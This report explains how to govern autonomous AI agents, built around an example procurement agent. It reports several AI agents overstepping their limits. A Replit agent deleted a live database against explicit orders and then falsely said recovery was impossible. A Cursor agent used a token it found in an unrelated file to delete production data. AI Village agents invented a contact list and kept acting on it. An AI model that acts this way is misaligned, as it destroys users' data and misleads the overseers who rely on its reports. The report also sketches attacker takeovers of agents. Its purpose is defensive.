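The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of "deployers", the Act's term for operators. They must monitor a high-risk system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

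Paying suppliers is not on the Act's high-risk list, so these duties would not normally apply to the procurement agent. If its operator adapted it to rank job applicants, the operator could take on the duties of a provider, including assessing the system. CERRE raises a harder case, in which an agent takes on high-risk work that no one deployed it to do. The Act does not clearly settle who would be responsible.

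Three American state laws apply to large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

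| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Assess the system before release and after a substantial modification | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Operators of high-risk systems | Monitor, keep logs, suspend risky use, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
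| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The three state laws do not require a company that merely runs a procurement agent to report incidents or commission audits. The company may learn something about its model's developer from the published frameworks, but not whether its own agent's permissions are correct. If it wants the vendor to report incidents to it directly or an independent assessor to examine the agent, it has to arrange this by contract.

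## Limiting the damage a failing agent can do

Suppose an attacker takes over the procurement agent an hour after it has passed every test. The attacker makes ten $10,000 payments a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop the agent. By then 300 payments have gone out, costing the organisation $3 million. If the payment system caps the agent's spending at $50,000 a day, it refuses the sixth payment and limits that day's loss to $50,000.

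The cap is a containment measure: it limits the loss from the takeover without making the takeover less likely. If the chance of such a takeover is 1% a year, the expected loss is $30,000 a year without the cap and $500 with it. Prevention alone would have to cut the chance to about 1 in 6,000 a year to achieve the same result. No practical amount of testing could confirm a chance that low, whereas staff can test the cap in a few minutes.

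A robust agent keeps working correctly in difficult conditions, for example by reading a badly scanned invoice without error. Resilience limits the damage when the agent does go wrong. An agent that fails once in ten years is very robust, but the organisation that runs it is not resilient if the agent has unlimited access to the bank account.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The operator could put the cap in the agent's instructions: "Never pay more than $50,000 in a day." The model would then have to keep a correct running total, apply the rule throughout a long task and give it priority over anything an attacker writes. It could fail at any of these, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its working summary contained an instruction not to.

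Before each transfer, a payment system adds the amount to the day's total in its own database and refuses the transfer if the result exceeds the $50,000 cap. The model can only submit a request, and the wording of the request doesn't affect the calculation. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that similarly enforces fixed rules at the boundary where the agent acts, instead of training the model to comply.

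Enforced limits can still have gaps. If the agent's credential lets it edit the payment system's settings, an attacker can raise the spending limit and then spend more. Several requests that arrive together could also all be approved if they are checked against the same outdated total, so the system must reserve each amount before it releases the money.

Instructions are still worth writing. They reduce the number of requests the payment system has to refuse, and they cover things that software checks poorly, such as the tone of an email to a supplier.

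### The checks on a payment request

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several mechanisms that together limit what an agent can do. For the procurement agent, a payment request could go through these steps:

1. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key that no other agent has.
2. It receives a credential that covers only this job and expires when the job ends.
3. A separate policy service checks whether this agent may make this payment now.
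4. The payment system compares the payment with the spending and rate limits.
5. The payment system makes or refuses the payment and records the result in a log that the agent cannot change.
6. If any check gives no clear answer, the payment stops and a person decides.

Giving each agent its own identity lets staff see which agent made a payment and block only that agent. If five agents share an account, staff have to suspend all five to stop one. The agencies also want systems to deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry of approved agents.

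A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Expiry gives less protection if an attacker controls the agent while it is running. At the rate in the example, the attacker could steal $1.5 million with a credential that lasts 15 minutes, then have the agent request a new one.

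The agencies use the example of a customer support agent that received broad access at start-up to show why every request needs a fresh permission check. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses can reach sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on saved permission decisions when it should check each time. With a fresh check, a permission that staff withdraw stops working at the next request. But the check cannot detect a fraudulent payment that falls within the agent's permissions.

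The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not properly separated the agents' environments. The procurement agent's operator could isolate it by running it on its own virtual machine and letting it connect only to the invoice store, the supplier records and the payment system. Isolation can fail too, as it did in OpenAI's test, so a system outside the agent's environment should enforce the spending cap.

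Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. The procurement agent normally makes almost one payment a minute. A limit of two a minute would have cut the attacker's 300 payments to 60, worth $600,000. That is still far more than the cap allows, but a rate limit also stops faults that don't directly cost money, such as agents handing a task back and forth until the system runs out of computing capacity.

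Limits also have to cover any helpers an agent starts. Otherwise, an agent with a $50,000 budget could start ten helpers with $50,000 each and spend $500,000. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes that delegated budgets must fit within the delegating agent's budget. It also points out that stopping a model partway through a run would require support from the model's provider.

Staff need logs to work out which payments to recover after a loss. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access and does both. A similar request to clean up the payment log would fail if the payment system wrote the log and the agent's credential could not alter it. The log should also record which tool or document led to each payment, because payments caused by an attacker otherwise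 look like the agent's own.

Software can detect some kinds of uncertainty, such as a missing supplier record or a policy service that does not respond. In other cases the model has to recognise its own uncertainty, and Rabanser and colleagues found this ability to be uneven. Developers can discourage it if they score every unfinished task as a failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) accepts a justified refusal to decide, or a referral to a person, as a valid outcome.

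Stopping has risks of its own. An attacker who overloads the policy service could halt every payment. A few hours' delay rarely matters for invoices, but an agent that controls the cooling in a data centre would need a safe setting to fall back on.

### Rules that software enforces while the agent runs

An operator could try to turn every policy into a rule that software checks before each action, but many policies are unsuitable. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes four conditions for a good candidate:

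- Software can observe the relevant facts before the action.
- The rule is clear enough to apply mechanically.
- The organisation can tolerate the interruption.
- A later review would come too late.

Koch applies the test to a procurement agent. The rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders passes the test, and so does the requirement for human approval above €5,000. The requirement that the ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable" fails because it needs too much interpretation. Koch would handle it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The method seems sensible, but Koch presents it as a proposal that still needs testing on real deployments.

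Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Eleven payments of $9,900 to one supplier could each pass a $10,000 limit but add up to $108,900. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. To apply such a rule, the checking software needs a reliable record of earlier actions, which is another reason to keep the log where the agent can't alter it.

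A behavioural contract collects rules of this kind in a form that software can check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) divides a contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. The division helps staff trace faults. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the organisation may lose money even though the agent has complied with the contract.

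Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, uses four parts: conditions that must hold at the start, conditions that must hold throughout, policies on matters such as spending, and steps for recovery. Rules are either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, while the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers quickly. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if both of these statements hold with probability at least p:

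- The agent breaks no hard rule during the session.
- Whenever the share of soft rules it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers, running each through 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. On average, the models met 97.3% of hard rules with contracts and 96.1% without. The difference was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 (94.6% with contracts, 91.4% without) and Mistral Large 3 (88.2% and 83.8%). Two others scored 100% either way. Contracts helped most where compliance was weakest, but they did not prevent every violation.

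The paper gives more prominence to soft rules. The software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with contracts and almost none without. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), cautions that agents without contracts had no way to report such violations. The figures therefore show that contracts make violations visible, but they are not evidence that contracts improve behaviour.

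When a model commits a soft violation, the software prompts it to correct itself. In longer sessions, this always worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. Like instructions, these prompts work only if the model follows them, so for payments the software should block the transfer before asking the model for a correction.

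The checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. If the procurement agent takes ten actions per payment, they add less than 17 minutes of delay over a month. Wrongly blocked actions probably cause more disruption, but Bhardwaj's metrics for the main comparison do not include them. Koch wants evaluators to measure them, along with delays, unfinished tasks and extra work for reviewers. He cites tests in which one system, ToolSafe, cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of ordinary tasks by about 10%. Good checks therefore do not always make an agent less useful, although about a third of the harmful calls still got through.

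If wrong payments are rare, most of the payments that even an accurate rule blocks will be valid. Suppose a rule catches nine of the procurement agent's ten wrong payments a month and also blocks 1% of the valid ones. Staff would review about 109 payments a month, of which only nine would be wrong. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about five and a half hours and stop wrong payments worth $13,500 on average. That is worth the time, provided that reviewers do not get used to approving everything.

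### Whether layers multiply protection

Security specialists recommend defence in depth, which means using overlapping controls so that one failure does not expose the whole system. If two checks each miss 10% of forged invoices and fail independently, 1% of the forgeries (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both.

Now suppose that 5% of forged invoices defeat both checks for the same reason. For instance, an employee may have entered a fraudster's account in the supplier record, which both checks treat as correct. Each check still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it misses 5 in 95. The share that gets past both is:

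0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² ≈ 5.3%

This is more than five times the figure for independent checks. Adding a third check helps only if it does not share the weakness:

| Checks, each missing 10% of forged invoices | Share that gets past all of them |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 1% |
| Two checks with a shared cause of failure in 5% of cases | 5.3% |
| Three checks with the same shared cause | 5.0% |
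| Two checks with the shared cause and one independent of both | 0.5% |

A third check against the same supplier record therefore adds almost no protection. It would be much better for the bank to check that the account holder's name matches the supplier's, because the bank uses its own records. A spending cap still limits the loss if every check misses a forged invoice.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents fail independently, using 18,000 retail and financial tasks such as applying refund rules and checking transaction limits. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If those failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, which was 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

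The first agent's bad work may have caused some of the second agent's failures, but the researchers found a similar pattern, with an overlap of about 83%, between agents that never saw each other's work. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably weaken it further.

The overlap was much smaller, at 29%, when the first agent used Grok 4.5, a far stronger model. That agent failed on only 1.7% of tasks, and the next agent also failed less often, but their failures were still far from independent.

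These results weaken the case for advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners, who suggest that redundant agents validate each other's outputs and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Three approvals from copies of one model may give little more assurance than one. An operator that follows the advice should use different models, and ordinary code for any check that a rule can decide.

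### Failures that spread between agents

A failure can also spread from one agent to the next. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a study of such failures, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), on 10 August 2026. The study found that few of the companies consulted deliberately connect their agents across business functions. But agents can still affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

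One cause is that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate. The stock-planning agent cannot make payments, but it could ask the procurement agent to pay a deposit. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking at every sensitive action that the person or department behind the request has authorised it.

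Agents also pass on errors. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent wrote a plan, a second carried it out and a third reviewed the work. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Requiring agents to pass information in fixed forms can prevent some of these errors. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that forwards a contractor's travel request as free text, without the starting point of the trip. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty field for the departure airport would halt the booking. The procurement agent could also send the stock-planning agent a field that states whether the goods have arrived, so that the stock-planning agent does not treat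 an approved invoice as proof of delivery.

A shared record can make an error harder to correct. In mid-2025, agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents used models from different companies. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have exposed the error.

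When agents vote on an answer, agreement that comes from shared weaknesses can be mistaken for confirmation. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models also tend to move towards the majority view during a discussion. Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers reduces this effect, but not the errors the models already share.

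Helpers started by an agent may keep running after staff shut down the main agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown apply automatically to every helper, that helpers have a fixed lifespan, and that the platform limit how many can run at once.

An operator can impose these controls only on its own agents. If a supplier starts answering emails with an agent, the operator's procurement agent is dealing with a system that the operator does not govern and cannot inspect. The operator can still limit what its own agent can do in response to any message from that supplier.

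### What limits cost

The $50,000 cap would badly disrupt the procurement agent's ordinary work. The agent pays out about $680,000 on an average working day, so the cap would hold back about 93% of the money. Staff would have to handle around 420 payments a day, which would take 21 hours at three minutes each.

The operator can reduce this disruption by applying the cap only where fraud is most likely. Suppose the agent normally sends $20,000 a day to bank accounts that the organisation first paid within the past 30 days. A $50,000 daily cap on payments to these accounts would rarely interrupt ordinary work, but it would stop an attacker from sending millions to a new account. The cap applies for 30 days because, if it covered only the first payment, an attacker could send $1 and then send the rest.

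This narrower cap gives no protection if the attacker controls an established supplier's account. The operator could also cap all payments at $1 million a day, a limit the attacker in the example would reach within ten minutes. The two caps together are much less disruptive than the original one, but they allow a loss of $1 million instead of $50,000. The operator has to decide whether it can bear that loss.

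Other limits reduce what an agent can do. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted often restrict customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from approved sources. This makes the agents easier to control but less able to solve unusual problems. Reid and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether organisations have viable uses for highly autonomous agents that deal with outsiders.

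Koch warns that people will bypass safety measures that make a system unusable. A manager who is tired of blocked payments might give the agent a broader credential, and the organisation would then be less safe than with a looser limit that people respect. Operators should therefore record how often each limit stops legitimate work and look for a narrow way to give the agent what it lacks. For example, a procurement agent without web access cannot check whether a new supplier is a registered company, but a tool that searches only the official company register would let it do so.

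## Undoing actions and keeping the service running

Even with both caps in place, the procurement agent could lose $1 million in a day. How much of that staff can recover depends on how far the payments have gone. They can easily cancel a transfer that the bank has not yet sent, but once the money reaches a fraudster's account, the organisation has to ask another bank to return whatever is left.

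Actions differ in how far anyone can undo them:

| Kind | What undoing achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Everything returns to its earlier state | The agent overwrites a supplier's address, and staff restore it from a saved copy |
| Compensable | A further action brings an acceptable result, at some cost | The agent pays an invoice twice, and the supplier refunds one payment |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect | The agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor |

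Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If a parcel has already gone to the wrong address, restoring the supplier's record does not fully undo the mistake.

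Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, adding one for actions with no effect and one for recovery that needs a person or an outside process. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and rated 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. An operator should therefore test whether it can undo an action rather than rely on a label.

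### Hard cases

An email can belong to any of the three kinds. If the mail server holds each message for a minute, cancelling within that minute undoes the action exactly. Once the message reaches another company, the sender can only request a recall, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats a sent email as irreversible. A second email can still compensate for a wrong delivery date, but not for the disclosure of confidential prices. An operator who has to give the email tool a single label should choose the one for the worst case.

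An order becomes harder to undo as time passes. Cancelling a $5,000 order may cost nothing until the supplier ships it. After that, the organisation might have to pay $950, made up of a 15% restocking fee and $200 for freight. If the supplier made the goods to order, it may refuse to take them back. Instructions for undoing an action should therefore include a deadline.

Errors are harder to undo once others have acted on them. Suppose the procurement agent records a delivery of 1,000 boxes as 100, and the stock-planning agent orders 900 more. A clerk then corrects a phone number in the same record. Restoring yesterday's copy of the record would erase the clerk's correction and leave the unnecessary order in place.

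Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar problem with text files. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests. They also tried a merge that removes only the agent's change, which preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

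### Ways to make actions reversible

A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a system at one moment, has to include everything that must stay consistent. Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, warns in its *Data recovery* guide that restoring an app's database does not restore its code. The snapshot also has to include the agent's own working record, because otherwise the agent may continue as if its steps had not been undone. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the record and the environment together.

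The agent has to wait while the software takes a snapshot. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that this took 0.8 seconds in one existing agent sandbox and 1.1 seconds in another. Restoring a system by copying its files and repeating the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

A staged commit separates preparing a change from carrying it out. For instance, the procurement agent could put approved payments in a batch that the payment system sends at 4 p.m. Until then, staff can remove a payment without involving the bank. Delayed deletion works similarly, with the system hiding the data immediately but erasing it only after a set period.

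Software can undo an agent's change if the action log stores the old value as well as the new one. It should first check that nobody has changed the value since the agent wrote it. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, reversals with this check restored the old value when that was safe and otherwise left the later change alone.

Many tasks involve several systems that no single snapshot covers. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long transaction into short ones and gives each a compensating step. If one step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. A purchase could look like this:

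| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Reserve $5,000 in the budget | Release the reservation |
| Place the order | Cancel the order or return the goods |
| Book a delivery slot | Cancel the slot |
| Schedule the payment | Remove it from the batch or request a refund |

If the warehouse has no free slot, the software cancels the order before it releases the budget. Otherwise, another purchase could spend money the organisation still owes. Irreversible steps should come as late as possible, when fewer things can still go wrong.

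Compensation "need not reverse every external consequence" (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). For example, a refund returns the money, but the organisation may have missed another payment in the meantime.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents and orders the compensations using a map of the dependencies between steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating tool and its inputs, which the model may get wrong. For payments, developers should write the compensating steps in advance as ordinary code.

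An idempotency key identifies a payment request so that a retry doesn't pay twice, but it works only if the bank recognises it. The software should derive each key from the invoice, because a new key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new payment. A key based only on the supplier and the amount would block the second of two genuine but identical payments.

### Experiments on recovery

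*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, with and without a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was that the remote service carried out the action but its confirmation never arrived. Agents using two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. When the researchers added the fault to those successful cases, the agents recovered in only 46.7%. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

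Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in only 21% of cases with simple retries. Request keys raised this to 33% when only some services recognised them. When every service did, the agents recovered in 97% of cases and never duplicated an action. Making every service recognise the keys therefore helped far more than using newer models.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. The commercial models had these recovery rates on four tasks with several steps:

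| Method | Fault before the action | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Request keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When a fault occurred partway through an operation, checking first worked on only one of the four tasks, in which the agent could look up the state of a cloud service. In a storage task, the agent could not see the half-finished upload. In a programming task, a leftover lock file blocked further changes. To recover, an agent must be able to see unfinished work and have a permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study. They also injected only one fault per run, so real outages could be harder to handle.

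*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents using it completed 57% of simulated retail tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished repairs, compared with 0% to 7% for sagas and five other approaches. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, and most businesses would see far fewer failed calls.

Rollback can also save work. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares returning to the start of the interrupted turn with resuming or restarting the task. After tool failures late in a task, two versions of rollback completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals. On average, the more efficient version used 6.5% more energy per completed goal than the best method for each type of failure, compared with 15.2% more for resuming and 18.7% more for restarting. These tests restored the tools as well as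 the conversation, but an operator cannot restore an outside bank's systems.

Research on recovery is still scarce. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, only 27 offered any form of rollback.

### Two deletions of live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to stop changing code, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. But the agent still had permission to change the live data. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised.

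After some queries returned no results, the agent wiped the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then reported that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version. According to LatestLY, Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. A user who trusted the agent's claim might have given up on recovery, so staff need recovery instructions from a source other than the agent.

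Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. In October 2025 Replit also began keeping deleted databases for seven days, according to Palmer (2025), its head of developer relations.

The agent can no longer modify the live database directly, but Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one when a user publishes the app. If the agent deletes a column in development and the user publishes without noticing, that deletes the column from the live database too.

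PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, suffered a similar deletion on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential error in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

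PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway did not let customers restrict tokens. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. PocketOS restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and expected that correcting the billing records would take weeks.

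Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full. PocketOS could not have counted on this. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Eleven days before the deletion, another customer had asked for a deleted volume back, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

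Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API, and Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of backups.

Neither agent needed the access it used to delete the data. Both companies recovered because usable data survived the deletion, but PocketOS had to work without its recent records in the meantime. Much of the evidence comes from the companies involved, which had reasons to defend their decisions.

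### Why stopping an agent is not recovery

Staff can stop the procurement agent quickly by revoking its credentials, but this does not finish or undo its work. Some orders may have no payment scheduled, and the bank may have made payments that the agent never recorded. Someone has to compare the agent's log with the bank's records before work resumes, or the organisation may pay some invoices twice.

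Stopping one agent can also mislead others. If the stock-planning agent treats approved invoices as proof of delivery, it may conclude from the missing approvals that nothing has arrived, and reorder goods already in the warehouse. The operator should therefore pause the stock-planning agent's orders or give it delivery records from another source.

Payments also keep arriving while the agent is stopped, at about 455 per working day. A clerk who takes three minutes per payment can handle 160 in eight hours. If only one clerk still knows the process, the backlog grows by about 295 payments a day and reaches almost 900 after three days. If that clerk is out of practice and needs six minutes per payment, the backlog grows by about 375 a day.

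### Running with reduced functions

The operator does not always have to choose between running an agent normally and switching it off. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend graceful degradation, which means keeping some functions available when others fail. The procurement agent could have these modes:

| Mode | Agent's work | Staff's work | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Pay established suppliers up to $1,000 | Handle all other payments | The fault affects only new suppliers or large payments |
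| Prepare only | Match invoices and draft payments | Check and release each payment | The agent's decisions have become unreliable |
| Read only | Answer questions about invoices | Enter and release payments | The agent may have corrupted records |
| Off | None | Handle urgent payments first | An attacker may control the agent |

Staff should switch modes by changing the agent's permissions, not its instructions.

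The agencies also recommend failover, or switching to a standby system. A standby agent that uses another provider's model would help during an outage at the first provider, but not if both agents rely on the same false supplier record.

Returning an agent to an earlier version takes more than restoring its old instructions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the agent's configuration, its tool versions and the compatibility of its memory among the things a recovery package may need to cover.

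A manual fallback can cover much less than the agent's normal workload. If a tenth of each day's invoices are urgent, a practised clerk can pay them in a little over two hours. The clerk needs access to the bank, written instructions and a list of due dates that stays available when the agent is off.

### Recovery targets and drills

Organisations commonly set two recovery targets. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time until a service works again. The recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured in time. An organisation that makes a backup every night can lose up to a day of data. PocketOS's first restoration was missing three months of data. Ding and colleagues found that researchers studying always-on agents had not adopted these targets.

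A retention period determines how long staff have to notice a mistake. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. A customer with seven days of history who notices a corrupted record after ten days can no longer restore the correct version from that history. A 48-hour retention period that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

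UK financial regulation starts from the service rather than the computer system. Since March 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority have required banks, insurers and certain other firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important business service. This is the maximum tolerable disruption, and it must include a time limit. Firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

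The rules cover services to outside users, such as a bank's payments for its customers, so they would not normally apply to a company's payments to its own suppliers. The procurement agent's operator could still use the method. For example, it could decide that no essential supplier should wait more than two working days past a due date, whether the delay comes from a faulty model, an attack or a bank outage. That limit would determine how many clerks the operator needs and which invoices they should pay first.

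A drill shows whether the organisation can meet its targets. For example, the operator could revoke the agent's credentials one morning and ask staff to pay urgent invoices by hand until the afternoon, while an engineer restores the previous night's supplier records to a separate test system. The team would time each task, check the restored records for missing entries, and compare every payment with the bank's records before restarting the agent. It might find that only one employee can log in to the bank, so nobody can make payments when that person is away.

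### The cost of being ready

Keeping enough spare staff to take over all 10,000 monthly payments would require about 500 hours of work a month. At $40 an hour, this would cost $20,000, more than the $15,000 in wrong payments the agent makes in an average month. Giving three clerks four hours of practice each month would cost $480 and could keep urgent payments going during a short outage. Full spare capacity makes more sense when even a brief interruption could do serious harm.

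Holding payments for a daily batch does little harm when invoices arrive weeks before they are due. Suppose the delay lets staff catch 60% of wrong payments, and the payments they catch total $9,000 a month. If the organisation would have recovered half of that money anyway, the delay saves $4,500 a month, while an hour of checking each working day would cost about $880. The same delay would be harmful for an agent that blocks stolen bank cards, because thieves could keep spending until the block took effect.

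Snapshots also slow the agent. If it takes ten actions per payment and waits one second for a snapshot before each action, the delays add up to about 28 hours a month. The operator can reduce the delay by skipping snapshots before actions that only read data.

Spending on recovery cannot undo an irreversible action. If the agent sends confidential prices to a competitor, restoring a backup does not take that information back. The operator has to block such actions in advance or have a person check them first.

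## Human approval and how much autonomy to grant

A person can check the procurement agent's work before, during or after each payment. An employee can approve the payment before the money leaves, watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or review the payment later and try to reverse it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend building all of these checks into an agent's workflow. They make different demands on the person:

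| | Approving each action | Watching with power to interrupt | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes per request, before the payment is due | Someone present whenever the agent works | Before the chance to recover the money runs out |
| Information | The exact payment and the steps that led to it | A live view of the agent's actions | A complete log, and bank records to compare it with |
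| Competence | Recognising a wrong payment | Recognising trouble early and stopping the agent safely | Tracing an error to its cause |
| Authority | To refuse, even if a supplier then has to wait | To stop the agent without asking anyone | To reverse payments and reduce the agent's access |

Having a person watch the procurement agent would work poorly. The agent works about 176 hours a month and makes ten wrong payments, so an observer would see one roughly every 18 hours. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites experiments from 1948 to 1950 in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people's ability to detect rare signals fell steeply within half an hour. Among the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), five give users no easy way to intervene before the agent finishes, and only five offer a mode for watching critical actions in real time.

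Reviewing afterwards takes less time because staff can check a sample. Checking 300 random payments a month at two minutes each would take ten hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, the sample would include a wrong payment in only about one month in four, so the checks would recover little money. But if the error rate rose to 2%, the sample would almost certainly reveal the problem.

### Where to place approval gates

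An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a person's consent. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where errors are costly. IMDA adds unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set for themselves. For the procurement agent, the classification could look like this:

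| Action | Impact of an error | Likelihood | Reversibility | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an established supplier $10,000 or less | About $918 on average | 1 in 1,000 | Supplier can usually refund it | No approval, sample reviewed later |
| Pay more than $10,000 | About $30,000 on average | 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the recipient | Approval |
| Make a first payment to a new account | Possibly the whole payment | Higher, because fraudsters use new accounts | Poor if the account is fraudulent | Approval |
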